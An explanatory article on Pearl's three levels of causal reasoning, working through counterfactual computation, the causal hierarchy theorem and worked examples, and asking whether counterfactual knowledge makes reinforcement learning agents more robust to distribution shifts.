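# Level 3 counterfactual reasoning in AI systems and robustness beyond interventional learning

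## What are the three levels of causal reasoning?

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels. Level 1 covers what an observer can infer from watching, and level 2 covers what will happen if someone acts, which is called an intervention. Level 3 covers counterfactuals, or what would have happened in a case already observed if someone had acted differently. The hierarchy has contributed to the claim that a machine that learns to act should be more robust, meaning better able to cope with a changed environment, if it learns counterfactuals than if it learns only from interventions.

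That claim is easy to confuse with the weaker one in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018), which argues that a machine cannot handle changed conditions without a causal model of its environment. This is a reason to go beyond level 1, but level 2 knowledge might be enough.

### Mechanisms and hidden noise

All three levels refer to one underlying object, a structural causal model. In the definition that Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give, such a model has four parts: the variables of interest, V; a set of background (or exogenous) variables, U, whose values come from outside the model; one function for each variable in V; and a probability distribution P(U) over the background variables. Each function has the form

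v_i ← f_i(pa_i, u_i)

where pa_i stands for the values of the variable's direct causes inside the model and u_i for the background variables that bear on it. The function is the variable's mechanism. The arrow marks an assignment that runs one way only: homework affects an exam score, and a clerk who changes the score does nothing to the homework.

The background variables U make up the hidden noise of a case, although much of this "noise" is unobserved fact. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives the examples of a patient's DNA, which the physician may not have, and the exact position of a robot with poor sensors. Once U is fixed at a particular value u, every variable in the model has one definite value, so chance enters only through the distribution P(U). Each u represents a particular patient, journey or roll of the dice.

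An intervention, written do(x), sets a variable X to the value x from outside the system. In the model, this means replacing the mechanism for X with the constant x and leaving the other mechanisms and P(U) unchanged. The idea is older than Pearl's work. The economist Trygve Haavelmo simulated interventions by modifying equations in 1943, Strotz and Wold wrote of "wiping out" an equation in 1960, and Pearl credits a 1991 lecture by Peter Spirtes with showing how the operation looks on a causal diagram. Pearl developed the hierarchy from the 1990s on, and *The Book of Why* (2018), written with Dana Mackenzie, brought it to a wide audience as the "ladder of causation." Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues then gave it a full formal treatment and named it after Pearl.

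### A question at each level

The notation changes from level to level along with the question:

- Level 1, observational: P(y|x), the probability of outcome y among cases in which one sees x. How likely is the disease, given the symptom?
- Level 2, interventional: P(y|do(x)), the probability of y if someone brings x about. If I take an aspirin, will my headache go away?
- Level 3, counterfactual: P(y_x|x',y'), the probability that the outcome would have been y under x, in a case where x' and y' in fact occurred. I took the aspirin and the headache went; would it have gone anyway?

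Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues give an invented example of a clinic where the answers at the three levels differ. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to a disease. If given a drug, every resistant patient survives and every other patient dies. Without it, 70% of the resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Doctors cannot see resistance, but they usually give the drug to patients with high blood pressure. In this population, only resistant patients have high blood pressure.

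At level 1, someone who only reads the records finds that 74% of treated patients survived, compared with 32% of untreated patients, and may conclude that the drug works. At level 2, the result reverses. If a health official gave the drug to everyone, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if the official withheld it from everyone, so the drug lowers survival overall. The records look favourable because the doctors gave the drug mostly to people it would save.

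For patients who went without the drug and died, the probability that it would have saved them is P(Y_{X=1} = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0), a level 3 quantity. A level 2 calculation adds up the probability of every setting u of the hidden noise that leads to survival under the altered mechanisms, while a level 3 calculation first discards every u that does not match what happened. The settings under which a patient goes untreated and dies have a total probability of 0.483, and those among them under which the same patient would have survived with the drug have a total probability of 0.0105. The ratio is about 2%, so withholding the drug rarely caused these deaths. Among untreated patients who lived, only about 11% would have lived with the drug, so the doctors chose rather well. No ordinary trial could measure the 2% figure directly, because the patients in question are dead, and a theorem in the same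 chapter shows that level 2 data almost never determine level 3 answers in general.

The do-notation cannot express level 3 questions. In *Causal Inference in Statistics*, Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) describe a driver who takes Sepulveda Boulevard, needs an hour to get home, and thinks, "I should have taken the freeway." The expression E(driving time | do(freeway), driving time = 1 hour) uses "driving time" for both the hour on Sepulveda and the unknown time on the freeway. The subscript in Y_x distinguishes the two. The driver's estimate for the freeway can also change after the trip, because the hour on Sepulveda is evidence about that evening's traffic (perhaps there was a brush fire). *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) describes level 2 questions as typically prospective and level 3 questions as typically retrospective.

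The philosopher Tim Maudlin, reviewing *The Book of Why*, questioned whether level 3 should be separate, objecting that nobody can think causally without also thinking counterfactually. Pearl replied in *On Tim Maudlin's Review of The Book of Why* (2019), a blog post, that one can phrase an intervention as a counterfactual but does not have to. For population averages, it is enough to have a causal Bayesian network, which is a causal graph with conditional probabilities attached. One computes the effect of an action by erasing the arrows that point into it, and randomised trials can check every such result. But Pearl sees no way to express in do-notation the question of whether drug D caused Joe's death. Maudlin may well be correct about how people think, but Pearl's reply seems right, because levels 2 and 3 require different information.

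### Abduction, action and prediction

Pearl, Glymour and Jewell compute a counterfactual in three steps. Suppose the mechanism for Y is Y = 2X + U, and in one observed case X was 1 and Y was 5. The counterfactual to compute is the value Y would have had in that same case if X had been 0.

1. Abduction: infer the hidden noise from the observation. Since 5 = 2 × 1 + U, U was 3.
2. Action: replace the mechanism for X with the constant 0, and keep U = 3.
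3. Prediction: run the altered model. Y = 2 × 0 + 3 = 3.

So Y would have been 3 if X had been 0. The level 2 question asks about Y under do(X = 0) without specifying a particular case, so answering it requires averaging over U. If a coin toss decides X, and U is 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the average of Y under do(X = 0) is 5/3, or about 1.67. The outcome 3 then has a probability of only 1/6, although it is certain for the observed case.

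These answers are consistent because averaging the individual counterfactuals over the whole population gives the interventional distribution. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) requires this of any well-defined method of counterfactual inference.

The procedure is the same with more variables. In the textbook's example, a student called Joe has the following scores, in standard deviations above the mean: 0.5 for time in a remedial programme (X), 1 for homework (H) and 1.5 for the exam (Y). The mechanisms are H = 0.5X + U_H and Y = 0.7X + 0.4H + U_Y. Abduction gives 0.75 for both of Joe's hidden terms, U_H and U_Y. If homework is set to 2 and the hidden terms are unchanged, Joe's exam score would be 1.9, which is 0.4 higher than his actual score.

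The evidence is often consistent with several values of U. Suppose the evidence in the coin-toss example is only that X was 1 and Y was at least 4. Then U was 2 or 3, with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, and the expected value of Y under X = 0 is about 2.33. This is an average, as at level 2, but only over the cases that fit the evidence.

### Where reinforcement learning stands

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes the state of an environment and acts on it. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed and done so far. The agent tries to maximise reward, and its regret is the expected reward it loses compared with the best available policy. Some agents also learn a world model, which predicts what follows an action in a given state, and use it to plan. A distribution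 shift is a difference between the environment in which an agent trained and the one in which people use it.

The simplest problem of this type is the multi-armed bandit, where the agent repeatedly chooses among a few options with unknown payoffs. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee express one as a structural causal model. Patients have a hidden age U, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Doctors give treatment 0 to patients with U of 0.8 or more and treatment 1 to the rest. A patient recovers if U is below 0.4 under treatment 0, or below 0.4 − Δ under treatment 1. With Δ = 0.2, a program that only observes the doctors' decisions records no recoveries under treatment 0 and a 25% recovery rate under treatment 1. A program that assigns treatments at random records recovery rates of 40% and 20%, respectively. Each further patient it then gives treatment 1 adds 0.2 to its regret.

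The second program gets the right answer because nothing about the patient influences its choice. Schulte and Poupart (2024) generalise this point in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*. Observed frequencies mislead when a confounder, an unobserved common cause, affects both the action and the reward. An agent that learns online, from its own actions, has access to whatever those actions depended on, so there is no confounder and the frequencies it records are level 2 probabilities. This may not hold offline, when an agent learns from someone else's records. For example, a human driver brakes on seeing the tail light of the car ahead. If the recording leaves out the tail light, a program that learns from it will wrongly estimate the effect of braking.

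For this reason, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues put reinforcement learning at level 2 in their table of the hierarchy, and *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) puts multi-armed bandits there. An ordinary world model also belongs at level 2, because it predicts a distribution over possible next states from a state and an action, with no input for what actually happened on a particular occasion.

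Even so, such an agent can answer some questions that sound counterfactual. Schulte and Poupart distinguish "what-if" questions from "hindsight" questions. A hockey player who passed the puck may ask the what-if question, "What if I had taken a shot?" If the player learns online, conditional probabilities are enough to answer it. The hindsight question, "I failed to score. What if I had taken a shot?", is harder because the failure is evidence about hidden circumstances that would also have affected the shot. The player needs a causal model that goes beyond conditional probabilities to answer it, no matter how much experience the player has.

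### What counts as a counterfactual

Machine learning researchers use "counterfactual" far more loosely, to describe an edited sentence, a maths problem with a changed number or a simulation rerun with another action. Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) found in *Executable Counterfactuals* that many tests of counterfactual reasoning in language models skip abduction and so test level 2 instead. They add that much of this work aims to improve robustness or remove bias and was never intended to be counterfactual in the causal sense.

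Their own test items are short computer programs with a hidden random number. One program draws r from the whole numbers 2 to 8. If the input x is above 15, it returns x + r when r is below 5 and r × x otherwise. If x is 15 or less, it returns r − x. Suppose the program returned −4 for x = 10. What would it have returned for x = 20 with the same r? The output −4 implies that r was 6, so the answer is 120. Without the observed run, the output for x = 20 could be any of seven numbers from 22 to 160. If r = 6 is given in the question, there is nothing left to infer, and the task drops to level 2 even if it is still worded as "what would have happened".

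When Vashishtha and colleagues gave both versions to o4-mini and Claude-4-Sonnet, two strong language models from 2025, accuracy was 25–40% lower on the version with r hidden. The models ran the code well enough but tended to make mistakes at abduction.

The same distinction appears in other uses of the word "counterfactual". Changing a language model's internals and sampling a new sentence is an intervention. To learn how a given sentence would have read after the change, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) infers the random draws behind the original sentence and reuses them. *World Models* (2026), a survey, also separates a counterfactual from a naive re-simulation, because the counterfactual keeps the noise inferred from the observed trajectory. *What is a counterfactual*, an introductory post on the forum LessWrong, gives the simplest version, which is whether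 the second run gets "the same" die roll or a new one.

Reasoning is at level 3 if it changes the action in an observed case while holding that case's hidden noise fixed. An edited training example does not meet this test unless someone has inferred the original's hidden circumstances and carried them over. A simulator that replays its recorded random draws under a different action meets the test without abduction, because the noise is already known. In a system with no hidden noise, the level 2 and level 3 answers are the same.

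## What does a counterfactual settle that an intervention leaves open?

Two systems can give the same results in every experiment and still differ in what would have happened in a particular case. A switch, a lamp and a hidden coin are enough to show this.

### Two machines with the same experimental record

Two machines each have a switch X and a lamp Y, both of which can be 0 or 1. On every run, a fair coin U that the experimenter cannot see lands on 0 or 1 inside the machine. In machine A, Y = U, so the lamp copies the coin and the switch does nothing. In machine B, Y = X xor U (exclusive or), so the lamp copies the coin when the switch is at 0 and shows the opposite of the coin when the switch is at 1.

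An experimenter who sets the switch and counts how often the lamp lights gets these probabilities:

- Machine A: P(Y=1|do(X=0)) = P(U=1) = 1/2, and P(Y=1|do(X=1)) = P(U=1) = 1/2.
- Machine B: P(Y=1|do(X=0)) = P(U=1) = 1/2, and P(Y=1|do(X=1)) = P(U=0) = 1/2.

A million runs would only bring the observed frequencies closer to 1/2. Observing the switch without setting it does not help either, as long as whatever sets the switch is independent of the coin.

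Suppose that on one run the switch was at 1 and the lamp stayed dark, so X = 1 and Y = 0. Would the lamp have lit with the switch at 0? In machine A, the coin must have been 0, and the lamp would have stayed dark. In machine B, 0 = 1 xor U, so the coin must have been 1. With the switch at 0, the lamp would have lit, because 0 xor 1 = 1. The answer is certain for each machine, but the two answers are opposite.

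Bareinboim and colleagues present the same example, with the coin relabelled, as a medical trial. The trial finds that a treatment makes no difference to the survival rate. A patient, S, took the treatment and died. Without the treatment, S would certainly have died in one model and certainly have lived in the other. They adapted the example from Pearl's, which he used to show why a causal Bayesian network cannot answer level 3 questions. A network with an arrow from X to Y and a probability of 1/2 at each setting of X fits both machines equally well.

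The switch in machine B changes the lamp on every run, turning it on in half of the runs and off in the other half. Its average effect is therefore zero, and experiments on X do not reveal the arrow from X to Y. Researchers who infer causal graphs from data usually exclude such cases by assuming "faithfulness", which means that any independence in the data comes from the graph and not from effects that happen to cancel. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem*, use the same pair of machines and note that machine B violates this assumption. The effects cancel only if the coin is exactly fair, so the machines behave differently if the coin is biased.

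### The coupling of outcomes

On any run there are two facts about the lamp: its state if the switch is at 0, written Y_0, and its state if the switch is at 1, written Y_1. In machine A they are always equal, and in machine B they are always opposite. The experimenter learns only one of them per run, because the switch cannot be in both positions during the same toss. (Someone who could rewind the machine and replay the toss would need only one replay to tell A from B.)

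Repeating each of two actions many times gives the distributions of their outcomes, Y_0 and Y_1, but not which value of Y_0 belongs with which value of Y_1. Level 2 gives only these separate distributions, while level 3 also gives the coupling, which is the joint distribution of the two outcomes. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* uses this difference to classify causal questions. The average effect of a drug is a level 2 quantity because it depends only on the separate distributions. The share of patients whom the drug harms is a level 3 quantity because harm means that the same patient would have done better without it.

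An experiment can answer some questions that sound like level 3. One example is "How would the people who took the drug have fared without it?", which can count as level 3 under Pearl's notation. If a coin toss decided who took the drug, the results of the untreated group give the answer. The coupling between outcomes with and without the drug matters when the question also mentions how the patients fared, as in "How would the people who took the drug and died have fared without it?"

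### Four response types

The hidden noise of a real case may be very complicated, like a patient's whole biology. But once it has a particular value, the mechanism for Y is simply a function from X to Y, and if both are binary there are only four such functions. Gresele and colleagues therefore replace the hidden noise with a variable that picks one of the four, a device they credit to work by Greenland and Robins in 1986 and by Balke and Pearl in 1994. Each case then belongs to one of four response types:

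| Response type | Y if X = 0 | Y if X = 1 | Share in machine A | Share in machine B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Follows X | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Opposes X | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

If X is a treatment and Y is survival, patients fall into four groups: those who die either way, those who live either way, those the treatment saves and those it kills.

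The four shares add up to 1, so three numbers are enough to specify them. An experiment supplies two, P(Y=1|do(X=0)) and P(Y=1|do(X=1)). One number remains free, as *Bounding probabilities of causation through the causal marginal problem* (2023) also finds by counting the constraints. Gresele and colleagues use the share of "always 0" cases as the free number and call it λ. If a is the probability of Y = 0 under do(X=0), and b is the probability of Y = 0 under do(X=1), the shares are:

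- always 0: λ
- always 1: 1 − a − b + λ
- follows X: a − λ
- opposes X: b − λ

The experiments are equally consistent with any λ from the larger of 0 and a + b − 1 up to the smaller of a and b, the range in which none of the four shares is negative. The share of cases in which changing X would change Y is a + b − 2λ. For the two machines, a and b are both 1/2, so λ can be anything from 0 to 1/2. Machine A has λ = 1/2, so flipping the switch never changes the outcome, while machine B has λ = 0, so flipping it always does.

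The gap between level 2 and level 3 grows quickly with the number of actions. If Y is binary and there are k possible actions, level 2 consists of k probabilities, one for each action. A response type specifies an outcome for every action, so there are 2^k types and level 3 requires 2^k − 1 numbers. These include the level 2 information, because each level 2 probability is a sum of the shares of response types. Level 2 and level 3 require 2 and 3 numbers with two actions, 3 and 7 with three, and 10 and 1,023 with ten.

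Experiments put limits on the missing numbers. In the clinic example of Bareinboim and colleagues, 40% of patients survive without the drug and 25% with it, so a is 0.60, b is 0.75, and λ, the share who would die either way, lies between 0.35 and 0.60. The drug would therefore kill between 15% and 40% of all patients and save between 0% and 25%. The full model gives 22.5% killed and 7.5% saved, but even a perfect trial could not distinguish this drug from one that kills 15% and saves nobody, or one that kills 40% and saves 25%.

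### The causal hierarchy theorem

The two machines illustrate a general result called the causal hierarchy theorem. Elias Bareinboim, Juan Correa, Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard proved it in their chapter on Pearl's hierarchy, which appeared in a 2022 Association for Computing Machinery book on Pearl's work.

Level 3 collapses to level 2 in a given structural causal model if every other model with the same variables and the same level 2 answers also has the same level 3 answers. In such a model, perfect experiments would settle every counterfactual. Level 2 collapsing to level 1 is defined the same way. The theorem is that the levels almost never collapse. It covers models with finitely many variables, each with finitely many values, whose mechanisms run in some order in time.

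The proof for level 3 changes a model slightly, in a way that no experiment could detect. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) gives a small example that amounts to adding a little of machine B to machine A. It takes a small probability ε from each of the types "always 0" and "always 1", and gives ε to each of the types "follows X" and "opposes X". The lamp still lights half the time at either setting, so level 2 is unchanged, but the probability that the lamp follows the switch rises from 0 to ε, so level 3 changes. Bareinboim and colleagues show that such a change is possible in any model with some non-trivial probabilistic relationship between its variables, which almost all models have.

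"Almost all" here means all except a set of Lebesgue measure zero. The list of a model's level 3 probabilities defines a point in a space with finitely many dimensions, and the points at which any collapse happens have a total volume of zero. If someone drew a model at random from any smooth distribution over this space, the probability that it collapses would be zero. Exceptions still exist, just as 1/2 exists among the numbers between 0 and 1 although a random draw will almost surely miss it.

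The theorem is a weak guide to how often exceptions occur in practice, because nobody draws environments at random from such a space. People build many systems to be deterministic. In chess, the position and the move completely determine the next position, so the effect of a move on the board is one of the exceptions. To tell whether a particular simulated environment has a gap between levels 2 and 3, one has to look at its noise rather than rely on the theorem.

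Ibeling and Icard prove a version that does not depend on a notion of volume. They call a hypothesis experimentally verifiable if some series of tests keeps the risk of wrongly accepting it below a fixed limit and, with unlimited data from every possible experiment, comes to accept it when it is true. No assumption strong enough to derive all counterfactuals from experiments is verifiable in this sense, even when the order in which the variables take their values is known. Anyone who relies on such an assumption has to defend it on other grounds, such as knowledge of how the system works.

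### What the theorem leaves possible

Bareinboim and colleagues warn in a footnote that their theorem is not a general impossibility result. A failure to collapse means only that level 2 leaves at least one level 3 answer undetermined. It may still determine or bound others, as it bounds the number of patients the drug kills. The theorem also concerns only what follows from data alone. With added assumptions, such as that a treatment never harms anyone, experiments can sometimes determine the coupling. Much of causal inference consists of finding assumptions that allow such conclusions.

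Data on further variables can help too. Suppose the lamp also needs power, which is sometimes off. One set of records covers the switch and the lamp, and shows that the lamp lights half the time at either setting. A separate set covers the power and the lamp, and shows that the lamp never lights without power. Nobody has recorded all three together. If the power is off in 20% of runs, independently of the switch, then at least 20% of runs are of the type "always 0". This rules out machine B, in which the switch changes the lamp on every run. The switch can matter in at most 60% of runs. If the power is off in half of the runs, the lamp must light whenever there is power, and only machine A is left.

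This example is a version of one in Gresele and colleagues. They also ran 1,000 random simulations for each of two ways of generating the data, and the second dataset narrowed the possibilities at least 30% of the time, occasionally by more than half. However, the method is biased. In their setting, with two independent binary causes of a binary outcome, it can rule out models in which the action matters in many cases, but never the model in which it matters in as few cases as the experiments allow, so it could rule out machine B but not machine A.

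The power example also bears on a doubt about level 3 that the statistician Philip Dawid raised in 2000. If no experiment on the switch could ever distinguish machine A from machine B, the difference between them may not be a fact about the world. But the machines differ inside, and measuring something other than the switch and the lamp can reveal the difference. Gresele and colleagues conclude that counterfactual claims can gain empirical content when more variables are observed. That seems a good answer where the hidden noise consists of ordinary unmeasured facts, like the power supply or a patient's DNA. It is less convincing if the noise is irreducibly random, since there would then be nothing further to measure.

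### When levels 2 and 3 coincide

There are two main cases in which an agent with complete level 2 knowledge has nothing left to learn at level 3.

Experiments settle the counterfactual when a system has no relevant hidden noise. Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of a coin that sets X, after which Y copies X. The coin affects only which action occurs, not what the action does, so each action has a single certain outcome and the two outcomes can be paired in only one way. With two actions and a binary outcome, it is enough for one of the actions to have a certain outcome. If a lamp is always dark with the switch at 0, the only possible types are "always dark" and "follows the switch", and an experiment with the switch at 1 gives the share of each.

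In the other case there is noise, but the agent observes all of it. The general formula for a counterfactual, which appears in Gendron, Witbrock and Dobbie (2023), in *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality*, shows why this is enough:

P(y_x | x', y') = Σ_u P(y | do(x), u) P(u | x', y')

The last factor is the result of abduction. If the agent has already seen u, that factor is 1 for the true value and 0 for all others. The counterfactual then reduces to P(y|do(x), u), the effect of an action in cases of a known kind, which is a level 2 quantity. If the coin in the machines were visible, an experimenter could take runs where the coin shows 1 and set the switch to 0 on some and to 1 on others. In machine A the lamp would light every time, while in machine B it would light only with the switch at 0. A few runs would be enough to tell the machines apart, without replaying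 any of them.

There is a continuum between these cases and the two machines. Suppose that, given everything the agent can observe, the lamp has a 5% chance of staying dark at one setting of the switch and a 10% chance at the other. The setting then changes the outcome in between 5% and 15% of runs. With the fair coin, the range was 0% to 100%. So the less an outcome varies given what the agent observes, the less a counterfactual can add.

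### What "exposing more causal mechanisms" can mean

Counterfactuals reveal more about the causal mechanisms than interventions do. Level 2 gives the overall distribution of outcomes for each action. Level 3 also gives the distribution over response types, which describe how each case would respond to every action. In the clinic, level 2 gives only the net fall in survival, while level 3 also gives how many patients the drug kills and how many it saves.

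Level 3 answers still don't determine the mechanism that produces them. If U is a fair coin, and Y equals X xor U in one machine and the opposite of X xor U in another, each coin result has opposite effects in the two machines. But both machines have the same shares of every response type, so the answers at all three levels are the same for both. Ibeling and Icard accordingly treat level 3 as a coarser description than the structural causal model, one that leaves out details of how the model computes its results. Knowing the coupling of X and Y also doesn't reveal what lies between them, such as the wiring from the switch to the lamp.

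Level 3 sometimes also reveals an arrow that averages conceal, as in machine B. An arrow from X to Y exists if Y follows X or opposes X in any cases, and experiments on X miss it when the two groups are exactly equal in size. Exact equality is rare in the same technical sense as collapse. Ibeling and Icard cite a known result that, for any given causal graph, the models in which effects cancel like this have measure zero. Near-equality is less rare, and a finite experiment may not be able to distinguish a very small average effect from none. Still, few arrows are impossible to find by experimenting on X, whereas the coupling is normally unknown wherever relevant noise stays hidden.

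## Why should counterfactual knowledge help when the environment changes?

Writers who expect counterfactual reasoning to make agents robust tend to argue either from imagination or from mechanisms. Moruzzi argues from imagination in *Climbing the Ladder* (2022), a philosophical paper without experiments. Moruzzi writes that causal reasoning may not be enough for an agent to generalise to unknown scenarios, and that the agent also needs counterfactual reasoning to project itself into situations it has never experienced. In the paper's example, Bob finds that playing basketball helps him lose weight. He notices what cycling has in common with basketball and concludes that cycling would work too. He also asks whether he would have avoided gaining weight if he had eaten less on holiday.

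Only the question about Italy is at level 3. The question about cycling is the one that puts Bob in a new situation, and it is a level 2 question about an action he has not tried. Moruzzi thinks sparse models built from reusable parts are promising for generalisation, but they do not require level 3 either. Pearl's own method for handling changed environments is the do-calculus, a set of level 2 rules for working out the effects of interventions.

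A better argument is based on mechanisms. Bareinboim and colleagues' introduction to causal reinforcement learning describes a growing understanding that robust decisions rely on some knowledge of the mechanisms behind an environment. An experiment shows only the combined effect of a mechanism and the hidden noise present at the time. An agent that could separate the two could revise its predictions when the noise changed. *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (2026) pursues both robustness and accurate counterfactuals by adding a module that arranges a world model's internal variables in a causal graph. But a graph by itself is level 2 knowledge, so the case for level 3 needs an example in which robustness depends on the coupling.

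### A new coin in the old machines

The switch, the lamp and the hidden coin can serve as an example. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 each time the lamp lights. In training the coin is fair, so both switch positions give an average reward of 0.5 per run in either machine, and the agent happens to settle on X = 1. Then someone replaces the coin with a biased one. The agent keeps choosing X = 1 and observes that the lamp now lights in only 10% of runs. How often would the lamp light if the agent chose X = 0 instead?

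- In machine A, the lamp copies the coin, so the coin must now land on 1 in 10% of runs. With the switch at 0, the lamp would still copy the coin and light in 10% of runs.
- In machine B, the lamp shows the opposite of the coin when X = 1, so the coin must now land on 1 in 90% of runs. With the switch at 0, the lamp would copy the coin and light in 90% of runs.

If the agent stays at X = 1, its regret is 0.8 per run in machine B and 0 in machine A. Everything it learned at level 2 in training is the same for both machines, so it cannot determine from that knowledge whether to switch.

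An agent that knows its machine is doing abduction on a whole population of runs: it infers the new distribution of the hidden noise from the outcomes of one action, and then predicts the outcomes of the other. With a star for the new environment, the calculation is

P\*(Y_0=1) = P(Y_0=1|Y_1=1) P\*(Y_1=1) + P(Y_0=1|Y_1=0) P\*(Y_1=0)

The starred probabilities on the right, 0.1 and 0.9, come from watching the lamp after the change. The other two are level 3 quantities carried over from training. They are 1 and 0 in machine A, so the right side equals 0.1, and 0 and 1 in machine B, so it equals 0.9.

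This works only if the mechanism has stayed the same. Suppose the coin is still fair, but a loose wire now keeps the lamp from lighting in 80% of the runs in which it would have lit. The agent again sees the lamp light in 10% of runs at X = 1. If it has machine B and attributes the change to the coin, it will expect the lamp to light in 90% of runs at X = 0, but the lamp will light in only 10%.

The level 3 probabilities must also stay the same when the noise changes. In machines A and B they always do, because the lamp reveals the coin. They may not in a third machine, whose hidden noise has four equally likely values, one for each response type. If the noise changes so that the lamp lights in 10% of runs at X = 1, even an agent that knows the mechanism perfectly cannot rule out any rate from 0% to 100% at X = 0. It can get a single answer, 50%, only by assuming that the change left P(Y_0|Y_1)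 the same.

Finally, a few trials of X = 0 would also reveal which machine the agent has. After the shift, a lit lamp at X = 0 is nine times as likely in machine B as in machine A. If the agent starts out thinking the two machines equally likely, two lit lamps in two trials make it about 99% sure of B. An agent that knew only that it had one of these two machines should move the switch to 0 without finding out which, because X = 0 does at least as well as X = 1 in both. Level 3 knowledge affects the decision only if the move is risky or carries a penalty. With a penalty of 0.5 per run for setting the switch to 0, the agent would gain a net 0.3 per run in machine B and lose 0.5 in machine A. The counterfactual therefore lets the agent adapt without new trials, and the value of that depends on how much the agent would have lost by running them.

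### When nobody can afford the trial

Cinelli and Pearl (2020) work out a general form of this argument in *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms*. In their example, borrowed from Anders Huitfeldt, Los Angeles runs a randomised trial of Russian roulette. Of the people assigned to play, 17.5% die. Of those not assigned to play, 1% die, all from unrelated causes. In New York, where nobody plays, 5% die over the same period. The mayor of New York wants to know how many people there would die if everyone had to play.

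The standard tool for such questions is a selection diagram, a causal graph with extra marks on the mechanisms that may differ between two populations. If the graph contains only the game and death, the mark has to go on death, because death rates without the game already differ. The diagram then gives no way to transfer findings from Los Angeles to New York without further assumptions.

Cinelli and Pearl add knowledge of how the game works. A person dies if their health fails, or if they play and are unlucky. Luck is independent of health, and its odds are the same in both cities. The level 3 quantity P(Y_1=1|Y_0=0), the share of people who would die if they played among those who would otherwise live, is therefore also the same in both. In Los Angeles it is (17.5 − 1)/99, or 1/6, as one would expect from a revolver with six chambers. In New York, 5% would die regardless and the game would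 kill a sixth of the other 95%, for a total of 20.8%.

Two cruder methods use only level 2 results. One adds the 16.5-point difference seen in Los Angeles to New York's 5%, which gives 21.5% and is close. The other multiplies New York's 5% by 17.5, the factor by which the game raised the death rate in Los Angeles, which gives 87.5%.

The calculation of 1/6 assumes that the game never saves anyone. Without that assumption, but with the same level 3 probabilities in both cities, Cinelli and Pearl's formula gives a range of 16.8% to 20.8%, which is still narrow enough to be useful to a mayor. Applying the probabilities from one city to the other is justified because people know how revolvers work; the trial data alone would not justify it. Cinelli and Pearl note that this justification would fail if New York's revolvers had a different number of chambers.

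### What robust agents must have learned

The main counterevidence is a set of theorems about what robustness requires. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) concludes that an agent that copes with many distribution shifts must have learned a causal model, but this model is a causal Bayesian network, which is level 2 knowledge.

In this set-up, an agent observes some of the variables in an environment, makes one decision and receives a utility that depends on the decision and some of the variables. A distribution shift is a "local intervention", which changes a variable's value according to a rule that uses no other variable. The rule might fix the value, add a constant to it or swap true and false. Random mixtures of such interventions also count. The agent knows which shift has occurred and must choose well without retraining. Handling unknown shifts is harder,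 so it requires everything that handling known shifts requires.

The theorems make several assumptions. The decision must not influence the variables that the utility depends on, so they cover classifying a scan but not steering a robot. No single policy may be best under every distribution of the environment, since otherwise the agent could ignore shifts altogether. The list of variables must include every common cause of two others, although the agent need not observe them all. The utility function is known. Given all this, Richens and Everitt prove three results:

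- Theorem 1: for almost all such tasks, the optimal policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of every variable that affects the utility, directly or indirectly.
- Theorem 2: if the agent's regret is at most δ under each of these shifts, its policies determine an approximate model. For small δ, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and the recovered graph may lack some weak arrows.
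- Theorem 3: conversely, a causal Bayesian network over such a list of variables is enough to find the optimal policy for any utility function of those variables, under any "soft" intervention, meaning any replacement of a variable's conditional probabilities that creates no causal loop. If the network is slightly wrong, the regret is in proportion to the error.

The proof infers the causal model from the agent's choices. *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) gives a small example. Two variables, A and B, can each be 0 or 1, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for guessing A correctly without seeing it. An outsider wants to know the probability that A = 0 when B is set to 0, which is 0.7. The outsider tells the agent that B will be set to 0 with probability q, and that otherwise A will be set to 1. Guessing 0 then gives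 an average reward of 0.7q, and guessing 1 gives 0.3q + (1 − q). The two are equal at q = 5/7, so an optimal agent guesses 1 when q is below 5/7 and 0 when q is above it. The outsider varies q, finds the value where the guess changes, and uses it to calculate the probability of 0.7. The same procedure with B set to 1 gives a probability of 0.1 that A = 0. The two probabilities differ, so B must be a cause of A.

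The full proof starts with the variables that directly affect the utility, then works backward through their causes. A post on the Alignment Forum, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, gives the intuition that an agent that keeps control of the utility through all sorts of disturbances must have taken into account whatever affects it, directly or indirectly.

Richens and Everitt also tried the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden binary variables, one of which caused the other. They computed the better decision directly rather than training agents, and chose between the two decisions at random wherever the worse one fell within the allowed regret. When the allowed regret was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the decisions, the procedure still found the right causal direction in about 90% of the environments,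 compared with 50% for guessing.

These results strongly support moving from level 1 to level 2. Suppose a program has learned from records how often a disease and a symptom occur together, and a painkiller then suppresses the symptom in everyone. If the disease causes the symptom, the absence of the symptom is no longer evidence about the disease. If the symptom causes the disease, suppressing it prevents the disease. The joint distribution in the records is the same in both cases, so a program that adapts correctly must have learned which causes the other from a source other than that distribution.

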